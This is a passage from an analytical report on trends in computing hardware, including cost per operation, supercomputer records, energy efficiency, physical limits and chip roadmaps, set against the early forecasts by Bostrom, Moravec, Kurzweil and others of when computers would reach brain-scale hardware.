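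Epoch AI measures performance in bit-operations, multiplying a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore gets the same score. The PlayStation 3, released in 2006 at $499 with a peak of 179 GFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, gave about 7 × 10^9 bit-operations per second per 2025 dollar, if prices have risen by 60% since. The average AI chip sold at the end of 2025 gave 1.4 × 10^12, about 200 times as much. Performance per dollar therefore doubled every 30 months, though Sony sold the console below cost, which makes the growth look slower.

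Energy efficiency has grown more slowly than computing per dollar did in the 2020s. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimate that 16-bit operations per watt in the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.34 a year from 2019 to 2025. They also report that the 64-bit efficiency of the best machines in the TOP500 ranking rose from 4.5 × 10^9 FLOP/s per watt in 2013 to 6.5 × 10^10 in 2023, or by a factor of 1.31 a year. Growth in 64-bit efficiency has since nearly stopped. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) put the most efficient machine of June 2026 at 7.3 × 10^10, only 13% above the 2023 figure.

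| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors per unit of area | To 2017 | 41% | 2 years |
| Transistors per unit of area | As reported in 2022 | Under 26% | Over 3 years |
| Peak bit-operations per second per 2025 dollar, console to AI chips | 2006–2025 | About 32% | About 30 months |
| Peak bit-operations per second per 2025 dollar, AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 49% | 20 months |
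| 64-bit FLOP/s per watt, most efficient supercomputer | 2013–2023 | 31% | 31 months |
| 64-bit FLOP/s per watt, most efficient supercomputer | 2023–2026 | 4% | 17 years |
| 16-bit FLOP/s per watt, leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 34% | 28 months |
| 64-bit FLOP/s, fastest machine in the TOP500 | 2008–2026 | 53% | 20 months |
| 16-bit FLOP/s, leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 150% | 9 months |

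### Where the supercomputer trend slowed

The average for the fastest machine combines rapid growth up to 2013 with slower growth since. Roadrunner sustained 1.026 × 10^15 FLOP/s in June 2008, and China's Tianhe-2 led the June 2013 ranking with 3.39 × 10^16, five doublings in five years. LineShine, the Chinese machine that led in June 2026, reached 2.198 × 10^18, six more doublings in thirteen years. The doubling time of the record therefore rose from 12 months to 26.

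Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the top machine's speed grew 1.45-fold a year between 1994 and 2023. This looks too low, because growth at that rate from Bostrom's December 1997 machine, which ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, would give 6 × 10^16 by June 2026, and LineShine reached nearly forty times that speed.

LineShine also took the record mainly by being bigger. It has 13.8 million cores, and its processors run at 1.55 GHz, about half the clock speed of a Pentium 4. It is 22% faster than El Capitan, the American machine it displaced, but uses 42% more power.

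Growth has been slower still lower in the ranking. A machine needed 2.13 × 10^15 FLOP/s to make the list in June 2024, according to *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026), and 2.66 × 10^15 two years later. At that rate, the threshold doubles about every six years. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* argued that the threshold would already have passed 10^16 FLOP/s if the old trend had continued. In November 2026, TOP500 (2026) reported that the ten fastest systems were the same as in June and that only 27 of the 500 were new, the fewest ever.

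The TOP500 ranking exaggerates the slowdown in one respect, because it now misses some of the growth it used to include. Owners choose whether to submit their machines, and the largest AI companies mostly don't. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the AI computing in their data rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. El Capitan, the largest public machine at the time, had 22% of the 16-bit performance of Colossus, the largest private machine they knew of.

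The benchmark behind the ranking also favours machines that do a lot of arithmetic on each number they fetch from memory. TOP500 publishes a second benchmark, HPCG, which uses sparse-matrix calculations, the kind that reduced the Cell to a few percent of its peak. LineShine leads that ranking too, but at 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, 1% of its speed on the main benchmark. Japan's Fugaku, which held the record in 2020, is a fifth as fast as LineShine on the main benchmark and nearly three quarters as fast on HPCG. A program limited by memory, as a brain simulation probably would be, has gained very little from the newest record machines.

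### Specialized circuits and shorter numbers

Brooks argues that steady growth in ordinary processors used to discourage other designs, because conventional computers would overtake an unusual machine, such as the Connection Machine, within a few years. Graphics processors were the main exception, because games needed more speed than ordinary processors could supply. When single processors stopped improving quickly, a specialized chip kept its advantage for longer, so designers had more reason to build one.

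The most important specialized circuit in AI chips is the tensor core, which multiplies small blocks of numbers in one step. A general-purpose core has to fetch and decode an instruction for every few operations, which takes energy and space that a tensor core can use for arithmetic. Using numbers with fewer digits also helps. The steps needed to multiply two numbers digit by digit grow with the square of their length, so halving the length can shrink the circuit to about a quarter of its size. It also halves the data the chip has to move.

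Epoch AI lists Nvidia's H200 at 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The H100s and H200s in Colossus average 10^15 FLOP/s per chip in 16-bit arithmetic with tensor cores. Lower precision and tensor cores together therefore make the same silicon about 15 times as fast, which is almost four doublings without smaller transistors. Epoch AI also finds that performance in a fixed 16-bit format rose by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years, with tensor cores and new number formats adding further gains.

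Supercomputers can use the same approach. A benchmark called HPL-MxP solves a set of equations mostly in low precision and then corrects the answer until it is as accurate as a 64-bit calculation. El Capitan is 9.6 times as fast with this method as with pure 64-bit arithmetic. The speedup is 24.4 times for a Japanese system built from Nvidia's B200 chips and about 16 times for one built from the older H200. Nvidia has been improving low-precision arithmetic faster than 64-bit arithmetic, which helps explain why 64-bit efficiency has barely risen since 2023.

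Lowering precision can provide only a few more doublings. Going from 64 bits to 8 takes three halvings, and three more leave numbers one bit long. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate for the brain's synapses, so a forecast of brain-scale hardware can count the gain from 64 bits to 8, but faster 4-bit arithmetic may be of no use.

### How much of the growth came from spending

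The performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. Pilz and colleagues divide this into two equal parts, a 1.6-fold yearly increase in the number of chips and a 1.6-fold increase in the performance of each chip. For the price version of Moore's law, the useful division is different, because the better chips also cost more. Hardware cost, adjusted for inflation, grew 1.9-fold a year, so

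growth in performance per dollar = 2.5 / 1.9 ≈ 1.32 per year.

That is one doubling every two and a half years. Measured in doublings, about 70% of the growth came from higher spending and 30% from more computing per dollar.

The leading machines at the start and end of the period, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit in early 2019 and xAI's Colossus in March 2025, illustrate the division.

| | Summit | Colossus | Increase | Doublings |
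| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips | 27,648 | 200,000 | 7.2-fold | 2.9 |
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 3.5 × 10^18 | 2.0 × 10^20 | 57-fold | 5.8 |
| Hardware cost in 2025 dollars | $200 million | $7 billion | 35-fold | 5.1 |
| Power | 13 MW | 300 MW | 23-fold | 4.5 |
| FLOP/s per dollar | 1.8 × 10^10 | 2.9 × 10^10 | 1.6-fold | 0.7 |
| FLOP/s per watt | 2.7 × 10^11 | 6.7 × 10^11 | 2.5-fold | 1.3 |

This report takes Summit's speed to be a tenth of the 3.5 × 10^19 that Pilz and colleagues give in a footnote. Their figure must be a mistake, because it would make Colossus less than six times as fast as Summit, and they put the ratio at over fifty.

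Buying more chips accounts for half of the doublings in speed between Summit and Colossus. Each Colossus chip is also about eight times as fast as a Summit chip, but the hardware cost per chip rose nearly fivefold, from about $7,200 to $35,000. At Colossus's prices, six years after Summit, Summit's $200 million would have bought a computer only 1.6 times as fast. Moore's two-year doubling would have given an eightfold gain.

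That comparison probably understates the gain in performance per dollar, because public laboratories often get discounts. Pilz and colleagues also expect their cost estimates to be within a factor of three of the actual cost in 90% of cases. If an ordinary buyer would have paid $600 million for Summit, performance per dollar rose 4.9-fold, doubling every 2.7 years, which is close to the trend for all the machines in the group. Even then, higher spending accounted for more than half of the doublings in performance.

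Epoch AI's newer sales figures lead to a similar conclusion. By its estimates, buyers spent $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars. Quarterly spending rose about 16-fold and performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the computing power sold per quarter grew about 40-fold. Measured in doublings, higher spending accounts for about 75% of that growth.

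Larger budgets bring forward Bostrom's dates for the best supercomputer, but not Moravec's for a $1,000 computer. Budgets can't keep growing at this rate for long. A supercomputer budget that starts at $7 billion in 2025 and grows 1.9-fold a year would reach $100 trillion, roughly the output of the world economy, by about 2040. The size of the economy doesn't limit performance per dollar in this way, so a forecaster should extend the trends in spending and performance per dollar separately.

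### Transistor size and leakage

Transistors can't shrink indefinitely because they consist of atoms. This limit is further away than the names of manufacturing processes suggest, because no important part made by a "2-nanometre" process measures 2 nanometres. A nearer problem is keeping control of the current as transistors shrink. The gate, the terminal that turns a transistor on and off, acts through a thin insulating layer. If that layer is too thin, electrons tunnel through it, which quantum mechanics allows even when they lack the energy to get over it. If the layer is thicker, the gate has less control over a short channel, and current leaks through when the transistor should be off.

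*The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025), a review of carbon-nanotube transistors, cites an industry roadmap that expects conventional silicon transistors to reach this electrostatic limit between about 2026 and 2028. After that, the current has to flow through a layer less than a nanometre thick so the gate can control all of it. Carbon nanotubes are thin enough and would allow shorter transistors, but the heat-driven leakage that stopped the threshold voltage from falling would remain.

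Forecasts of when silicon will reach its limit deserve some suspicion, since Bostrom expected this to happen in about 2007. Manufacturers have also changed the transistor's shape, from a flat channel to thin sheets with the gate wrapped around them, and they plan to use that design until at least 2029.

### Landauer's limit and the Bekenstein bound

Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit at

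E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Colossus uses 300 million watts for 2 × 10^20 operations per second, or 1.5 × 10^-12 joules per operation, about 500 million times the minimum for one bit.

However, a single operation erases many bits because the circuit overwrites all its intermediate results. If a 16-bit operation erases a thousand bits, the remaining gap is about 500,000-fold, or 19 doublings. Closing it would take 45 years at the 1.34-fold yearly improvement that Pilz and colleagues measured.

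Practical computers would reach a limit sooner, because switches that use so little energy are unreliable. Each time a switch with an energy barrier E operates, the chance that heat flips it by mistake is roughly e^(−E/kT). A chip with 10^11 transistors switching a billion times a second makes about 3 × 10^27 switches a year. To have only one error a year, it needs a barrier of 63 kT, about 90 times Landauer's minimum. That removes six and a half doublings and shortens the 45 years to about 30. The energy needed to send signals along wires brings the limit closer still. Designs that never erase information could in principle avoid Landauer's limit, but nobody has built a useful computer that way.

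The Bekenstein bound, which Bostrom used to show that growth must end eventually, is much further off. It limits the information in a sphere of radius R containing energy E to

2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. For one kilogram of matter within a radius of ten centimetres, this comes to about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, or about 10^12 bits. The gap is a hundred doublings, two centuries at one every two years, so the bound has no bearing on forecasts for the next few decades.

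### The cost of each new generation

Bostrom reported in the late 1990s that a modern chip factory could cost over $2 billion. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the figure at over $20 billion, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia, Apple and many others, has budgeted more than $65 billion for three factories in Arizona. Without adjusting for inflation, the cost of a factory has grown tenfold in about 28 years, doubling every eight or nine.

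A company with modest sales would struggle to afford a new chip factory, but the chip market has grown faster than the cost of factories. Buyers of AI chips alone spend $60 billion a quarter, enough to pay for a new factory every month. The cost of factories is therefore unlikely to stop progress while AI spending remains high. It would become a problem if that spending fell, because a factory takes three to five years to build and its owner has to guess demand that far ahead.

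Even if factories are affordable, greater density helps the price version of the law only if each transistor gets cheaper. *Photons = Tokens* claims that below 3 nanometres each further doubling costs more per transistor, but gives no prices to support this.

The evidence is stronger for memory. *The Future of Memory* (2025) reports that the cost per byte of DRAM, the usual main memory in computers, has been flat for more than a decade. Each bit needs a capacitor to hold its charge, and the capacitor is a deep, narrow structure that is expensive to etch. A smaller cell therefore takes less space but costs as much to make. The cells of SRAM, the faster memory used for caches, can no longer shrink at all. They depend on pairs of closely matched transistors, and at this size manufacturing errors make the two differ too much. Logic circuits avoid this problem because every stage restores the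 signal to a clean 0 or 1.

Research has also become more expensive. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, compares growth in chip density with research effort, measured as the industry's research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. By this measure, keeping density doubling at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 7% a year, halving about every ten years.

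This finding quantifies Bostrom's warning about what would happen if funding levelled out, though it does not give a date for the end of Moore's law. If the number of researchers stayed fixed and their productivity kept falling at the same rate, the doubling time would rise from two years to four after one decade and to eight years after two decades.

### What the roadmaps promise

TSMC's plans are the best guide to transistor density over the next few years. Its N2 process entered production around the end of 2025, and its next full generation, A14, is due in 2028. TSMC promises that A14 will run up to 15% faster than N2 at the same power, or use up to 30% less power at the same speed. In Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology*, TSMC's Kevin Zhang says density will increase 1.23-fold for logic and at least 1.2-fold for chips that mix logic with other circuits.

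At Moore's two-year rate, density would grow about 2.4-fold in two and a half years. A 1.23-fold gain over that time implies a doubling time of more than eight years. Energy efficiency improves faster, with the work done per joule doubling in about five years. Chips made this way would also run slightly cooler, because 1.23 times as many transistors, each using 70% of the power, would use 14% less power per unit of area. Heat therefore does not limit density in this generation.

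The steps after A14 are smaller. According to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC unveils A13 process at North American forum*, A13 shrinks the chip's area by a further 6%, and N2U, an improved version of the 2-nanometre process, increases speed by 3 to 4%. TSMC (2026) plans to start producing A12 in 2029, with the power supply on the back of the chip so that it doesn't compete with the signal wiring for space. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that A16, the first process with this feature, has slipped to 2027. TSMC has no plans to use High-NA EUV, the newest lithography machines, which can print finer lines, before 2030.

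*Photons = Tokens* lists a new Nvidia generation every two years, with Vera Rubin in 2026 and Feynman in 2028. It repeats the company's claim that each gives roughly five times the throughput for running AI models, which would be a doubling every ten months. Epoch AI measured growth of only 49% a year, or 2.2-fold in two years, so Nvidia's claim either is based on one favourable task or includes gains from more expensive hardware and better software. TSMC's improvements in density and speed multiply to at most 1.4-fold per generation. Nvidia would have to get the remaining factor of 3.5 from new circuit designs, lower-precision numbers, larger chips and faster connections between chips.

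### Memory and power shortages

Epoch AI estimates that logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, accounted for only 13 to 14% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and the end of 2025, while memory's share rose from 52% to 63%. As in Amdahl's law, logic's small share limits how much cheaper logic can reduce the total. If logic is 14% of the cost of the components, halving its price reduces the total by 7%, and making it free would reduce it by 14%. Denser logic still helps by making each chip faster, but only when memory can supply the extra data.

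The memory in these chips is also scarce. It consists of DRAM stacked in layers, as in the method Bostrom praised in 1998, and is connected to the logic by advanced packaging. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together consumed over 90% of the world's supply of both this memory and advanced packaging in 2025. Their purchases can therefore grow only as fast as suppliers add capacity. A shortage also raises prices, so computing per dollar can stagnate for a time even while the technology improves.

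Electricity is the other constraint. If the trends Pilz and colleagues identified continue, the leading machine in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. They consider the chips and the money likely to be available, but no existing industrial site uses that much power. Companies could spread one calculation over several sites, but they would then have to move data between them.

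So far, data centre builders have kept finding more power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI puts the doubling time for the record in computing capacity at seven months. Its *Trends in AI* reports that the largest known site in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If it does, and no larger site opens first, the doubling time for the computing record between those dates will be nearly a year.

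### How long the growth could last

Epoch AI expects growth in AI computing to continue through 2030, with good reason. A one-gigawatt data centre can be built in about two years, so much of the capacity for 2028 is already planned or under construction. Demand is also strong. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

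Prices could also fall without better technology. Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Some of this difference arises because Epoch AI values Google's chips at what Google pays to have them made and Nvidia's at the market price, which includes a large profit. If competition forced Nvidia to give up most of its margin, buyers could perhaps get twice as much performance per dollar.

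The main reason to expect slower growth is financial. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings, and lenders would want to see profits. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the computing capacity added each quarter has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect buyers waiting for Nvidia's next chips.

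If budgets stopped growing, the leading machines would improve only as fast as computing per dollar. Their speed would then double every 20 to 30 months, according to estimates for the 2020s, instead of every nine. Even that rate depends on high spending, which pays for research and new factories, and on gains from specialized circuits that designers can't repeat indefinitely. A forecaster who assumes fixed budgets should treat 20 months as optimistic and expect the doubling time to lengthen if nothing replaces these gains.

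## How the hardware forecasts turned out

Most of the dates in the early forecasts have now passed, so the forecasts can be compared with real machines. Bostrom's dates for supercomputers were right. Moravec's date for a $1,000 machine was right if the peak speed of a graphics card counts, and Kurzweil's was too early either way.

| Forecast | Target | Forecast date | First machine to reach it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
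| Bostrom, 1997 | 10^14 ops, best supercomputer | 2004–2008 | Blue Gene/L, March 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1997 | 10^17 ops, best supercomputer | 2015–2024 | Summit, June 2018 |
| Bostrom, 2000 | 10^17 ops, best supercomputer | Before 2019 | Summit, June 2018 |
| Hall, 2007 | 10^13.5 ops for $1,000 | About 2020 | A graphics card of 2020, at peak |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 ops for $1,000 | 2020s | A graphics card of 2025, at peak |
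| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 calculations for $1,000 | About 2023 | None by 2025 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^18 FLOP/s for $1 million | 2019 or 2042, depending on the trend | None by 2025 |

### Blue Gene/L and Summit

Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 FLOP/s in March 2005, when IBM had installed only half of it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NNSA/LLNL supercomputer breaks computing record* reports 1.353 × 10^14 FLOP/s on Linpack, the benchmark used for the TOP500 ranking. The record had doubled about every 13 months since December 1997, Bostrom's starting point. The full machine reached 2.806 × 10^14 FLOP/s that autumn, and no other computer had yet passed 10^14, according to TOP500's *November 2005* (2005).

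Using peak speed instead would hardly change the date. TOP500 lists the half-size machine with a peak of 1.835 × 10^14, so the quarter-size version of November 2004 had a peak of about 0.92 × 10^14, just short of the target.

In its report on the November ranking, eWeek described Blue Gene/L as nearly three times as fast as the average human brain. That is true only on Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. On Bostrom's upper estimate, the machine had less than a three-hundredth of that power.

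Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was the first machine to sustain Bostrom's upper figure of 10^17 FLOP/s. TOP500's *June 2018* (2018) lists it at 1.223 × 10^17, and ServerWatch's *Top500 Supercomputer List Crowns New U.S. Champ* (2018) confirms that no earlier system had sustained more than 10^17. China's Sunway TaihuLight had a theoretical peak of 1.254 × 10^17 in 2016 but sustained only 0.93 × 10^17 (TOP500, 2016). Both 2016 and 2018 fall within Bostrom's range of 2015 to 2024, as does 2020, when Fugaku passed the unrounded estimate of 2.5 × 10^17.

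From December 1997 to Summit, the supercomputer speed record doubled about every 15 months, midway between the two rates Bostrom had used. If it had doubled only every two years, as transistor density did, it would have reached 10^17 around 2030.

In 2000 he forecast that a machine would reach 10^17 operations per second before 2019. One did, about six months before the deadline, but only because two errors in his forecast offset each other. He had expected a machine to reach 10^15 in 2005, and none sustained that speed until Roadrunner in 2008. The record then doubled about every 17 months, faster than the two years he had assumed.

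### Other ways of measuring supercomputers

No machine has reached 10^17 FLOPS on HPCG, a sparse-matrix benchmark that is closer to a brain simulation than Linpack is. TOP500 (2019) lists Summit at 2.93 × 10^15, about 2% of its Linpack speed, and TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists the leader, LineShine, at 2.2 × 10^16. If the record keeps growing at its average rate since 2019, it will reach 10^17 in about 2031. That may be optimistic, because Fugaku reached 1.6 × 10^16 in 2020 and the record has risen by only 38% since.

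Bostrom did not specify a benchmark, but the speed he quoted for Blue Gene/L is close to its Linpack result, so Linpack is the fairer test of his forecast.

Lower precision moves the result the other way. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) describes Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge with more than 4,000 graphics processors. It can perform 3.17 × 10^17 FLOP/s on 64-bit numbers and up to 2 × 10^19 on 8-bit numbers, 63 times as many. That difference is six doublings, or six to nine years at Bostrom's rates. His estimate assumed five-bit signals, so a comparison based on 64-bit arithmetic sets a stricter test than necessary. Lux also has 1.1 × 10^15 bytes of fast memory, enough for 11 bytes at each of 10^14 synapses.

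Computing per dollar doubled about every 16 to 18 months over the two decades to Summit, so larger budgets do not explain its speed. A machine of 3 × 10^12 ops ordered in 1997 cost $94 million, or close to $190 million in 2025 dollars. Summit's hardware cost $200 million on Pilz and colleagues' figures, or perhaps $600 million without a discount. The price version of Moore's law thus held up well for supercomputers up to 2018, six years beyond the limit Bostrom had set on its use.

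He was wrong about who would own the fastest machines. He thought AI researchers might get brain-scale hardware up to ten years after the leading supercomputer centres. By November 2026, 27 machines in the ranking sustained at least 10^17 FLOP/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). AI companies had far more computing power than any of them. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the two largest AI sites together have the computing power of 2.1 million H100 chips. Each chip peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so the two sites peak at about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists LineShine at 7.92 × 10^18 FLOP/s in mixed precision, less than a two-hundredth as much.

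### What $1,000 buys

American consumer prices have roughly doubled since Moravec's 1998 forecast, so his $1,000 is about $2,000 in 2025 dollars. In January 2025 Nvidia introduced the GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for games, at $1,999. The table uses Nvidia's specifications. Its last row assumes a sparse calculation with six bytes per synapse, limited by how fast the card's memory can supply data.

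| Measure | Operations per second | Compared with Moravec's 10^14 | Compared with Kurzweil's 10^16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64-bit peak | 1.6 × 10^12 | 1/60 | 1/6,000 |
| 32-bit peak | 1.05 × 10^14 | About equal | 1/95 |
| 8-bit peak, with tensor cores | 8.4 × 10^14 | 8 times | 1/12 |
| 4-bit peak, with tensor cores | 1.7 × 10^15 | 17 times | 1/6 |
| Sparse calculation | 6 × 10^11 | 1/170 | 1/17,000 |

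Moravec's date is therefore right for peak speed with numbers of 32 bits or fewer, but not for 64-bit or sparse calculations. Epoch AI's figures for AI chips sold at the end of 2025 support a similar conclusion, since $2,000 bought about 1.75 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The card's price excludes the rest of the computer, and many buyers had to pay more than the list price.

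Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, used a stricter test, rating brains by the speed and memory of the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic their behaviour. He allowed 10^14 bytes for a human brain. The card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so storing 10^14 bytes would take about 3,100 cards, which cost over $6 million.

A graphics card is also not quite a general-purpose computer. A sixteen-core desktop processor that runs at 5 GHz and finishes four instructions per cycle on every core performs 3.2 × 10^11 instructions per second, about 300 times too few. In 2009 Moravec lengthened his forecast to another 20 or 30 years, or 2029 to 2039. Even that may be too short for the main processor of a home computer, which is what he was considering. Starting from 3.2 × 10^11 in 2025, and with his implied doubling time of 18 to 27 months, such a processor would reach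 the required speed between about 2037 and 2044.

Also in 2009, Hall concluded from the price of graphics processors that his own forecast, 10^13.5 ops for $1,000 by about 2020, had been too pessimistic. But his original date was almost exactly right. Nvidia's RTX 3080 of September 2020 had a peak of 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s and a list price of $699. Between Hall's 2009 prices and that card, computing per dollar doubled only about once every three years. Graphics processors had brought a jump that put computing per dollar ahead of his trend line, and the slower growth that followed brought it back to the line.

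Kurzweil's date fails on every row of the table. In 32-bit arithmetic, the hardware fell short by 6.6 doublings, which would take 11 to 16 years at the rates of the 2020s. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement — how soon?* quotes a more ambitious forecast of his, in which a $1,000 machine equals one brain around 2020 and an average personal computer equals 1,000 brains in 2029. By his own estimate, the 2029 forecast requires 10^19 calculations per second. To reach that from 10^14 in 2025, a personal computer would have to double in speed every three months.

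His 10^16 is much more affordable for an employer than for a household. At the end of 2025, AI chips with that peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic cost about $114,000, or a little over $4 an hour over three years of continuous use, excluding electricity. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, had put the cost at $1,000 an hour and expected it to fall to $100 in about four years. Over the same three years of use, Bostrom's 10^17 costs about $43 an hour. Sandberg and Bostrom's $1 million, adjusted for inflation, bought about an eighth of their 10^18 at the end of 2025. On current trends, it will buy the full amount in the early 2030s, between their two dates.

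### What a correct date proves

The success of Bostrom's forecasts is moderately good evidence for the growth rate he assumed. His ranges were only four and nine years wide, and a forecast based on a doubling time of 24 months would have missed both dates. The success is weaker evidence for the induction behind the forecasts, since a single series of record machines is only one case.

The hardware results are no evidence for his brain estimates. IBM's Blue Gene/L would have passed 10^14 operations per second in 2005 whatever the brain's true requirement was. In the 1998 commentary that Hanson began, Sandberg estimated that requirement at 10^16. He assumed that the cortex has 10^8 columns of neurons, each connected to about 1% of the others, and multiplied the resulting 10^14 links by 100 spikes per second. By that estimate, brain-scale hardware arrived in 2011 with Japan's K computer.

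Moravec defended scaling by volume. A given amount of brain tissue takes about the same resources from the body whether it forms one large neuron or two small ones, so he expected brains to have evolved to do as much computing as possible per unit of volume. But he conceded that the retina might do more computing per unit of volume than average brain tissue, because it has to be thin and transparent, or less, because that requirement restricts its design. He could not tell whether his estimate was too high or too low, and the history of supercomputers has not settled the question.

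### The years between the hardware and capable AI

The dates mattered because Moravec expected AI to improve as fast as researchers' computers did. In his exchange with Hanson, he called computer power "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time.

Bostrom similarly argued that AI had stagnated in the 1970s and 1980s because computers were no more powerful than an insect's nervous system, and researchers' programs had roughly an insect's intelligence. He expected faster hardware to remove that cause of failure. For the software, he offered what he called a wild guess that by 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to imitate them.

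In October 2005, Bostrom noted that Blue Gene/L had exceeded Moravec's estimate of the human brain's processing power, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. He still saw no major breakthrough in his last postscript, in March 2008. There he explained that he had set out "the case for" superhuman AI in the first third of the century without denying that there was a case against. All things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

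The clarification is consistent with the paper, which treated software as a separate problem. It also makes the forecast hard to test, because neither an early nor a late arrival would be strong evidence against a probability somewhere below one half. He had committed himself only to the claim about hardware.

Language models that could converse, write programs and answer university exam questions appeared in 2022 and 2023, more than seventeen years after Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 FLOP/s. The delay was partly because Blue Gene/L was used for nuclear weapons work, while AI researchers used much less powerful machines. Many of them took up neural networks because of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that ran on two gaming graphics cards with a combined peak of about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate. By then, at Hall's 2009 prices, a laboratory could have bought 10^14 FLOP/s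 in cards for about $25,000, so cost was no longer much of an obstacle.

Grace wrote in 2015 that if Moravec's estimate was right and hardware mattered far more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun. Knowing that computers had passed the human level without incident would rule out the view that hardware is overwhelmingly important, and would be weaker evidence against the view that it is fairly important. In 2017, AI Impacts made the same inference from its estimate that human-level hardware might already exist. Neither could be sure, because estimates of the brain's computing power differed too much to tell whether computers had passed that level.

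Bostrom's software forecast was wrong. He doubted that backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, would be much use for large ones, because training time rose so steeply with size. He expected researchers to need learning rules closer to the brain's. Instead, they trained very large networks by backpropagation, with far more hardware than he had allowed for and little help from neuroscience.

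### Running a brain and training one

The early forecasts gave the computing power needed to run a brain in real time, but a machine that learns must also be trained. Even if it learned as efficiently as a child, training it to the level of an 18-year-old at the brain's own speed would take 18 years. A laboratory that wanted to finish in three months would need a computer 72 times as fast, which means more than six further doublings, or six to nine years at Bostrom's rates.

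Moravec wrote in 1998 that large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, would process the training data, and that manufacturers would then copy the result into every robot. But his forecast gave a date only for the $1,000 machine.

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy based a 2020 forecast on training. She estimated how large a neural network would have to be to match the brain, how many examples it would need to learn from, and how much computing the training would take. She then extended trends in hardware prices, spending and algorithms to estimate when someone could afford that much computing, and reached a median date of about 2050. On this view, brain-scale hardware was necessary for AI but not sufficient.

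Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The complete Blue Gene/L would have needed over 2,000 years to perform that many, and Moravec's factory computer, at 10^17 operations per second, would have needed about six. Summit could have done it in under seven months if a program had sustained a third of the machine's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

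The gap has two parts. Until about 2018, no computer could have trained such a model in a reasonable time. Better ideas could have produced one only if they greatly reduced the computation needed for training. For roughly the last five years of the gap, the hardware existed, but researchers lacked the methods, the prepared data or a reason to spend so much on a single program. The first part supports Moravec's view that hardware determined the pace of progress, though the computing power needed was far more than one brain's worth.

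GPT-4's training also used about 35 times as many operations as a brain performs in 18 years, if the brain performs 10^15 per second. Either current methods need more computing to learn than a child does, or the brain estimate is too low. This comparison does not show which, and GPT-4 and a child learn different things.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2021 that no forecast of this kind can work. He made the argument through a series of imagined conversations, the first with Moravec in 1988. Moravec had estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second, and he expected supercomputers to reach that speed and bring strong AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky considers the hardware forecast nearly right and says it came true in 2008. The fastest computers actually reached that speed around 2000, so the wait for AI has been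 longer than he assumed, which strengthens his argument.

In his account, the arrival of AI depends on three things: how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. The computing required falls as knowledge grows, and AI becomes possible once the rising supply of computing meets that requirement. The brain provides one data point for the requirement, the amount of computing evolution used without any knowledge of design.

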